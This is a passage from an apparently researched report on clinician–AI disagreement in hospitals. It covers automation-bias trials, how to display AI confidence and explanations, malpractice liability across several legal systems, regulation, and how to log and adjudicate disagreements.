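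Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from either group's score. The 90% in the abstract appears to be a median. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, so their improvement to 82% includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again without it.

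The trial used the same cases and marking scheme as Goh's 2024 trial, in which access to plain GPT-4 hardly helped. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the structured comparison. They may be right, but their physicians also had more practice with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Neither arrangement kept both judgements independent, because whichever of the two went second had already received the other's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in 3% when the AI had. A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has committed to one. The trial did not test that arrangement.

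Reviewing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Whether to record the expert's view first

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's output. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group changed what they had recorded in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed.

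On findings that experts usually agree about, seeing the AI's output immediately raised radiologists' accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, seeing it immediately raises accuracy overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and the AI in this study was right on 94% of all findings. But the study had so few radiologists that these differences are imprecise, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups (91% and 90%).

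The physicians in Everett's trial did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first, though the difference in their overall scores could be due to chance. Both studies therefore suggest that recording a view first does little for accuracy by itself. It is useful because it exposes disagreements for someone else to settle. The hospital should require clinicians to refer these disagreements in serious cases, because the radiologists who had recorded a view first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

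Recording experts' judgements before they see the AI's answer also lets a hospital measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to count the correct initial judgements that people abandon for a wrong output. A hospital that normally shows the AI's answer first can still record initial judgements on a sample of cases.

Having the physician judge first adds little time. Cases in Everett's trial took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. The radiologists took about the same time either way.

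Software that makes suggestions during the consultation rules out a separate first view. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested such a system with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it, and consultations took 10.7% longer. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it, though this difference could be chance. The AI isn't independent here either, because it works from the answers to whatever questions the doctor chose to ask. (At least one author works for the vendor.)

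### Whether to show a confidence figure

Clinicians may respond more to how the software displays a confidence figure than to the number itself. In the X-ray study, a red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48% of the findings it scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those it scored between 55% and 59%. A few points of confidence can hardly justify that jump.

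Probabilities can also make a wrong explanation more persuasive. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 Chinese medical students chose drugs in 15 written cases with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was either one recommendation or two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, with or without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and 6.6 points with probabilities. The 12 clinicians interviewed and observed for *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) disliked probabilistic language.

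A hospital should show a confidence figure only after testing it on its own patients. When the software displays 70% confidence, about 70% of those outputs should prove correct. If the hospital has enough cases, it would be even more useful to show how often similar outputs were right when the clinician disagreed.

### Whether to show an explanation

Across both formats, Khanna and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Explanations therefore help on average if the AI is right more than 44% of the time (4.9 divided by 11.2), and this AI was right in 73% of cases. But competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, so the AI would have to be right more than about 78% of the time for explanations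 to help them on average. A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so an explanation's fluency is a poor reason to believe it.

Other evidence suggests that explanations don't protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

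The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with either no AI, a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of that gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. In the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, seeing the reasoning made no significant difference.

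Listing alternatives was worse. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top diagnosis on the list 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for either of the other formats. These percentages come from only a few cases, but a larger experiment on treatment also favoured a single recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians complex cases with imperfect advice. Always following the single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw it chose the best treatment in 56.3%, compared with 47.9% for those shown two or three options and 47.1% without AI.

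The advantage over no AI could be due to chance, but the physicians clearly didn't just copy the advice. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and some said that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. So advice can be useful even when it is wrong, if the clinician has the time and knowledge to improve on it.

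The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words instead of 63, so reading them would take about half a minute longer. A shorter explanation would list the two or three facts behind the recommendation so the clinician can check them against the patient. One physician in Everett's trial caught an error this way. The AI had reported a fever, but the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual cut-off.

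### Whether to require a reason

There is little direct evidence on whether requiring a reason leads to better decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which suggests that having to justify a decision could matter. But if clinicians must type a reason only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing is faster, which gives a tired doctor an incentive to agree.

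It would be fairer to ask the clinician for a reason whenever the two initial answers would lead to different actions, whichever answer the clinician finally chooses. If that happened in 26 of 100 cases and each reason took 20 seconds to type, typing them all would take about nine minutes. The reason should include a fact that a colleague can check, such as "the shadow was there in 2021".

### A protocol for each situation

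The following steps combine results from separate experiments, so a hospital should try them on a small scale first. For a case that can wait:

1. The software analyses the case without the clinician's opinion and keeps its answer hidden.
2. The clinician records a diagnosis or plan and says how sure they are.
3. The software shows one recommendation, the main facts behind it and, if the hospital has tested it, how often such recommendations are right.
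4. The clinician checks those facts and keeps or changes the plan. If the two original answers called for different actions, the clinician gives a one-line reason.
5. If they still differ and a mistake could do serious harm, a colleague examines the case, then sees both answers without being told whose they are, and decides. If the choice depends on what the patient wants, the clinician explains both options and the patient chooses.

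In an emergency, typing a first opinion could delay treatment. Research on whether time pressure increases automation bias is also inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the shorter protocol is mainly a way to save time:

1. Staff immediately begin whatever is safe under either view, such as checking vital signs and calling the prescriber.
2. If the AI's output is not yet on the screen, the clinician at the bedside states their own view aloud before opening it.
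3. The software shows a single recommendation without a long explanation.
4. The prescriber asks whether anyone knows a fact that makes the recommended treatment dangerous. Adam Hart could have answered in three words: "She's on dialysis."
5. The prescriber decides, and staff record both original views once the patient is stable.

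## Weighing liability and legal limits

A clinician who disagrees with the software for good reasons can still be wrong and be sued. Fear of a lawsuit can lead clinicians to choose whichever option seems legally safer before anyone has weighed the evidence.

In both the US and Germany, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Disputes about AI mostly concern the breach. The test is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances, so a clinician can be wrong without being negligent. In the US, a lay jury usually applies that test after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

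### Two ways to be wrong

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, most legal experts regard AI as a tool, so a doctor who carelessly acts on a flawed recommendation can be liable, just as they can be for misreading a test. This risk gives doctors a reason to stick to customary treatment whatever the software recommends.

If a clinician rejects correct advice, the patient's lawyer can show the court the warning that the clinician dismissed. The review adds that if an AI tool becomes part of standard care, ignoring it could itself count as negligence. This risk gives clinicians a reason to agree with the software.

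When the software flags a scan, a doctor can often avoid both risks by ordering another test, since few patients sue over a needless scan. The extra test may still worry the patient, and it costs money. A doctor deciding whether to give a treatment such as a large dose of fluid has no such option, because giving it and withholding it can both cause serious harm.

Legal scholars once expected the first risk to dominate and discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with an invented lawsuit. A patient with ovarian cancer suffered harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. The advice was either the standard dose or a nonstandard one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably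 careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings are easier to interpret when grouped by the dose she received:

| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

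(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

US adults rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose. They therefore judged a doctor who kept to standard care less reasonable if the AI had advised something else. German physicians, who resemble the experts a German court might appoint, rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it.

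These effects are small, and every average was above the scale's midpoint. The researchers also excluded 44% of the lay participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. But *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among US adults in March 2020, so it is probably not a fluke. People in both countries thought no worse of a doctor for accepting unusual AI advice than for rejecting it.

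### Mock juries and missed findings

Dismissing an alarm seems to be riskier than declining a dose. In an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, participants read about a radiologist whom a patient or family had sued for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or a lung cancer (682). They then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The versions differed in what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff:

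| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The AI's flag raised support for the plaintiff by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI had also missed the problem, the radiologist did slightly better than with no AI, but those differences could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who misses the same problem as the AI therefore gets little protection. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says contradicting a correct AI flag could be worse for radiologists than missing the finding with no AI.

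That is true of a single miss, but AI may also reduce the number of misses, so a radiologist who sometimes accepts its flags could lose fewer lawsuits overall. Suppose a radiologist without AI misses 20 brain bleeds, and every case goes before jurors like these. The radiologist would lose about 11 cases. Now suppose the AI flags 15 of the 20 bleeds, and the radiologist accepts ten of those flags. The radiologist would still miss ten bleeds, including five that the AI flagged, and would lose about six cases. Accepting three of the 15 flags would be enough to break even.

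Disclosing the error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. The differences in the cancer case were smaller and could be due to chance, if the groups were about equal in size. Even for the bleed, it isn't obvious that the figure should have helped. If half the flags are wrong, half are right, and a 50% chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look again. Jurors may have taken the figure as a sign that the software was unreliable. Still, the chance of a bleed is lower than 50% once an expert has looked at the scan and seen nothing, so a court most needs to know how often the software is right when radiologists disagree with it.

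A later experiment by the same group suggests that procedure matters too. The 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before the flag and again afterwards. The university describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff, but these percentages make it about 40%. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment.

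This gives radiologists a legal reason to record their own view first, as in the protocol for cases that can wait. But jurors blamed radiologists less when they took a second look, even though it changed nothing for the patient. In Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray study, radiologists who had recorded their findings first seldom changed them, so a hospital could satisfy a jury with a second look that is only a formality. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news service, reports that nobody knows whether double reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

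Mock juries are a poor guide to how often doctors will lose real lawsuits. Participants read a short account, heard no rival experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. They were asked only about the duty of care, but a real plaintiff must also prove that the breach caused the injury. Most malpractice claims settle before trial. In a real case, the defence would probably introduce the software's error rate, so the 72.9% may not apply to a trial with competent defence lawyers. There are also few precedents to compare the results with, as Bettelheim notes in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). The experiments do show that mock jurors can judge the same missed bleed as more or less negligent depending on what the AI found and how the radiologist used it.

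### Patients' reactions

A radiologist who plays down an AI finding may also find it hard to reassure the patient. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that lung screening had found a nodule and to choose between a repeat scan in six months and a more detailed scan immediately. When the AI recommended the immediate scan and the radiologist recommended waiting, 47.9% followed the radiologist, compared with 63.0% to 64.5% in the other three groups.

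Following the radiologist did not mean the same thing in every group, so it helps to count how many people wanted the immediate scan:

| Who was worried | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|
| Nobody (radiologist alone) | 37.0% |
| Nobody (radiologist and AI) | 36.7% |
| Only the AI | 52.1% |
| Only the radiologist | 64.5% |

A warning from either the AI or the radiologist made people more likely to want the scan, and the radiologist's warning had more influence. The AI estimated the chance of cancer at 5% to 15% and the radiologist at 1% to 2%, so a cautious person could reasonably want the scan without thinking the AI was the better reader. Still, participants rated the less worried radiologist 6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. Lower ratings give doctors another reason to order tests they consider unnecessary.

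*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, most of them in the UK and the US. Participants held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and said they were more likely to sue it, when only AI had been involved than when only a physician had.

The second experiment compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. On average, people rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.59 for AI alone and 4.82 for a physician alone. The rating was 5.68 when the physician had only limited oversight and 5.38 when the physician reviewed the AI's output, neither clearly different from AI alone. But it fell to 4.87 when the physician made an independent assessment and then took account of the AI's. People were also less inclined to complain in that case. Their willingness to sue appeared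 to fall from 4.62 to 4.09, but the difference could be due to chance.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* concludes that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. That is honest only if the collaboration exists. A hospital that describes a ten-second sign-off as an independent assessment is likely to be in a worse legal position once a lawyer obtains the time stamps showing how short the review was.

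### Who should carry the risk

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that the clinician's veto moves responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors. They give the example of an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on an ultrasound scan that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document the decision and reassure the patient, and could be sued if the software proves right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes busy clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't inspect.

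US law can reinforce that shift. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If courts apply the same reasoning to clinical AI, a developer could disclose that its software misses some cancers and leave doctors to find them. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers also found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

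The objection is strongest where reviewers can't do what the law assumes they can, as with the endoscopists in the Barrett's experiment and the health workers in Nigeria. Price (2026) similarly argues in the law paper *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that research shows physicians are poorly prepared for this burden.

A hospital's own rules can make the pressure worse. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital that makes clinicians liable for harm if they override a correct AI recommendation. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. Suppose such a review would assign a third of the blame to a clinician who followed a wrong recommendation, and that either mistake would do the same harm. Overriding then exposes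 the clinician to more expected liability than following whenever the AI has more than a 25% chance of being right, so a doctor who is 70% sure the AI is wrong would still lower their expected liability by following it.

The hospital's rule also penalises clinicians for being wrong, even if they acted reasonably. If the rule kept the reasonableness test from negligence law, the hospital would judge whether the override made sense on the facts available at the time.

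The American Medical Association wants to move liability in the other direction. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover the vendor's legal losses. In November, the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Future of Health Care*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

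How reasonable a liability shield is depends on how legislators would write it. A doctor shouldn't be liable for a software defect that no careful doctor could have noticed. But the AMA also wants physicians to keep the final decision, and a broad shield would protect them even when they made that decision carelessly.

There are good reasons to keep clinicians liable for some mistakes. Sometimes only the clinician at the bedside knows a fact that would prevent harm. If clinicians were not liable for ignoring such a fact, an injured patient might have no claim against anyone, because the software had worked as designed. In principle, the negligence standard already protects clinicians who make reasonable mistakes.

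The claim that liability makes clinicians more careful has less support. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups and had them diagnose ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Those told that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, compared with 59.2% in a control group given no such statement. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, a drop that could be due to chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less well. The group reminded about responsibility specifically when they disagreed with the AI did best, at 71.7%.

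Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them could be sued over a written case. The control group may have assumed that they were fully responsible, as doctors usually are, which would explain why telling physicians so made no difference. The reminders are worth testing on a ward, but their effect could wear off, as with any other alert.

A fair division of liability would depend on what each party could have prevented. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for effective human oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor with 200 renewals to approve by noon lacks the time, so the hospital that set the deadline should bear most of the blame for an error the doctor approved. The developer should be liable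 for defects in the software, and the clinician for missing facts that were obvious at the bedside.

Dividing liability this way could leave an injured patient suing three parties that all blame one another. A hospital can reduce that problem by compensating the patient and then recovering the developer's share, unless it has given up that right in an indemnification clause.

### What the rules allow

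The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* explains that this category may include medical AI that an outside body must approve under device law. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

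Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinician to approve every output. A hospital could treat the output as advice, send disagreements to arbitration, or let clinicians veto the output before a deadline, as long as the people responsible can intervene effectively. Letting AI decide alone is legally harder, partly because EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

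The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now should still ask for a system that meets Article 14.

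A revised EU Product Liability Directive will also make developers easier to sue. It covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A doctor's failure to catch the defect will not reduce what the developer owes the patient, which answers part of Toro-Tobon and colleagues' objection.

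In the US, the main federal question is whether the software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software is exempt if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A drug alert that shows its rule can qualify, but software that reads scans can't. These rules govern the product and don't settle who prevails in a disagreement, so a hospital can choose to treat the software's output as advice, require reasons for disagreeing or use a second reader. But an exempt advice tool would probably lose its exemption if the developer changed it to act without a clinician.

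State laws further limit the choice in different ways. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, according to an AJMC overview. Licensed therapists there can use AI for administrative support but can't let it make therapeutic decisions. Texas allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records it creates and tell the patient. California requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

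Japan has a simpler rule. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a 2018 government notification defines AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician. A Japanese hospital can decide how to present the AI's advice and whether to ask for a second opinion, but it can't let the software make the final diagnosis.

Utah's prescription pilot is the main exception to the requirement for a clinician's approval. The state can temporarily relax its rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with it. Under the terms announced in January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that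 class. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions. A hospital in another state would need similar permission to let software renew prescriptions without a prescriber.

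## Logging disagreements and settling who was right

A hospital needs to know what the software and the clinician each concluded, and what happened afterwards, to divide blame fairly or decide whose judgement to follow next time. Hospitals' records systems already track who opened a chart and when. But *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no widely adopted standard for recording each use of an AI model.

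### What to record

Noori and colleagues propose a logging format called MedLog. Its nine fields cover the time and other identifying details, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and any feedback. No field is reserved for what the clinician thought before seeing the output, so a hospital that wants to settle disagreements would need to add one.

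| What to record | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| Model version and alert threshold | An update can change the output for the same patient |
| The data the AI had, and how old they were | A fact may have been missing or out of date |
| The output and confidence, as displayed | Running the model again may give a different answer |
| The clinician's view before seeing the output | Otherwise a clinician who was persuaded looks like one who agreed all along |
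| The clinician's view afterwards, and whether they opened the output | Rejecting advice and not reading it need different remedies |
| What staff did over the next day or two | The first click may not be the final decision |
| The reason | It may reveal a faulty alert or a fact the AI lacked |
| The later outcome, and how the hospital learned of it | A biopsy is better evidence than hearing nothing more |

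An intensive care unit in Bern, one of four places that tried MedLog, used software that estimated each patient's risk of circulatory failure, partly from lactate, a blood test that can reveal poor circulation. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake the lower score for a sign of recovery. If the log stored the score but not the age of the test, a nurse who stayed worried would seem to have contradicted reassuring evidence.

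A log of disagreements needs the model's exact output because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. When a San Diego hospital repeatedly asked a model whether the same patient had severe sepsis, pairs of the model's answers agreed 88.4% of the time.

A study by McCoy and colleagues shows why the record should cover at least the first day of the patient's care after an alert. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, clinicians overrode 400 of 487 alerts about drugs for patients with kidney injury, but changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Even if those 228 included all 87 drugs whose alerts they had accepted, clinicians changed or stopped the drug after at least 141 of the overrides.

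Reviewers also need the clinician's first draft, because the final note alone does not show what was corrected. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics in 2024, before the trial there. Physicians found harmful AI advice in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first note contained a risk that was gone from the final one.

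The Bern software produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in under four months, more than any committee could read. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping a compact record of every output and full details only for some, such as those from risky cases or the weeks after an update. The hospital should also keep full details of a random sample, since a log of unusual cases would miss errors that everyone accepts as routine. Even then, the log will omit clinicians' use of chatbots on their own phones.

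### Fixed reasons and free text

Choosing a reason from a fixed list is quick, and the reasons are easy to count, but clinicians may pick whatever gets them past the alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, studied 2.8 million overrides at ten US sites. Together, the sites offered 177 different reasons, and one site offered 100. In about 4% of the overrides with a reason, the clinician chose one unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Most often, clinicians chose a reason that said they would monitor the patient or take precautions, but doing so usually required a separate order. Some chose "Defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify a pharmacist.

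Clinicians rarely type a comment when they override an alert, and the comments are often useless. At the two hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

The few meaningful comments can be very valuable, though. For *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read samples of the comments on 120 alert rules at Partners HealthCare in Boston and found that 62 of the rules were broken, meaning that an alert had appeared at least once when the rule's own logic said it should not. Another 13 failed to account for something relevant in the chart. One rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking carvedilol, because the software filed carvedilol under a different class of drug. One clinician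 wrote, "He is on beta blocker!" Another rule treated a spoiled potassium sample as a missing result, and correcting it cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474.

The number of comments on a rule did not predict whether it was faulty. Ranking rules by words and punctuation in their comments that suggest irritation worked better. Of the 20 highest-ranked rules, 16 had a fault, compared with 12 or 13 expected by chance. Partners now emails the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts.

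A well-chosen preset reason for overriding alerts can also help identify faults in them. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examines overrides in six intensive care units. Clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever used it. Two reviewers examined the 93 cases that concerned doses, allergies or interactions, and judged the override appropriate in 61 (66%). Several cases revealed specific faults to fix, such as dose rules that failed to allow for dialysis.

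The reason was much more informative for some alerts than others. Reviewers approved 40 of 48 allergy overrides and 21 of 30 dose overrides, but none of the 15 interaction overrides. This was partly because they judged an override inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. A clinician who called the warning inaccurate may have meant that harm was unlikely.

Even after someone chose the reason, staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries while the patient was in intensive care, so the same false warning could appear again. The software also didn't let anyone who chose a fixed reason add a comment. A hospital would learn more from a short list of reasons suited to each type of alert, with an optional comment box and someone responsible for acting on the comments. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert,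 the fixed reasons mostly described the doctor's next step, such as repeating the measurement. The comments added that a patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for it.

### How to adjudicate

A clinician's reason is only one side of the argument. Adjudication means establishing afterwards, by outcome or blinded review, who was right. A hospital could do it in six steps:

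1. Before looking at any cases, write down what will count as a correct answer.
2. Select every disagreement that could have caused serious harm, a random sample of the others, and a random sample of agreements.
3. Reduce both answers to the same plain form, such as "admit" and "send home", and show them in random order without names. A language model's polished prose would otherwise give it away.
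4. Ask two reviewers to judge separately, from the information available at the time, which answer was right and whether each was reasonable.
5. Then reveal the outcome, if there is one. A biopsy or a blood culture can overrule the reviewers on who was right, but it does not make a reasonable decision careless.
6. Send cases that remain disputed to a third reviewer, and report how often the first two differed.

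Reviewers check a sample of the agreements to catch mistakes that the AI and the clinician share. Suppose the two agree in 880 of 1,000 cases. If reviewers check 100 of the 880 and find three in which both were wrong, the best estimate is about 26 shared errors among the 880. With so few found, the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 75.

A single verdict can hide disagreement between reviewers. In McCoy's study, reviewers agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases and on whether the clinician's response was appropriate in 78%. In the end, they judged 17% of the responses inappropriate. Two people who each picked 17% at random would agree 72% of the time, so 78% is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The reviewers of the "Inaccurate warning" overrides agreed much more (94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87 after correcting for chance), perhaps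 because their criteria were more specific.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even good reviewers often can't tell who was right, because a patient usually receives only one of the two proposed treatments and nobody sees what the other would have done. The same problem arises when some patients are never tested. Suppose the AI flags a tumour on 100 scans where doctors saw none, and the doctors biopsy the 20 patients who worry them most and find eight cancers. The AI was right at least eight times, but anywhere from none to all of the other 80 patients could have cancer. The hospital could offer a safe follow-up scan to 20 of those 80, chosen at random. If the scans found one cancer, the hospital could estimate that about four of the 80 have cancer.

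Treatment can also prevent the event that the AI predicted. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases, the log will show 10 correct warnings instead of 40. Retraining the software on that log would teach it that the warning signs are mostly harmless.

A MedLog pilot in Ho Chi Minh City avoided part of this problem. Alerts about worsening tetanus went to a study doctor who was not treating the patients, and the treating staff recorded the disease's progress without knowing about the alerts. For one patient, the study doctor dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts for that patient were false. A hospital can run unproven software this way, but it could hardly keep hiding alerts from treating staff once it knew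 they were reliable.

An alert can also help produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. In Bern, patients had a 74% chance of a lactate test within four hours of an alert and a 60% chance at comparison times. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests because of the alert, or because they had noticed the same deterioration themselves. Either way, the software's developers define circulatory failure partly by a high lactate result, so more testing can find more cases among patients with alerts.

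Patients who return for tests are not typical either, as the follow-up scans in the lung-clot study showed. Because of these gaps, each verdict should carry a label showing how strong its evidence is, such as "definitive test", "patient's later course" or "reviewers' opinion only".

### A worked example

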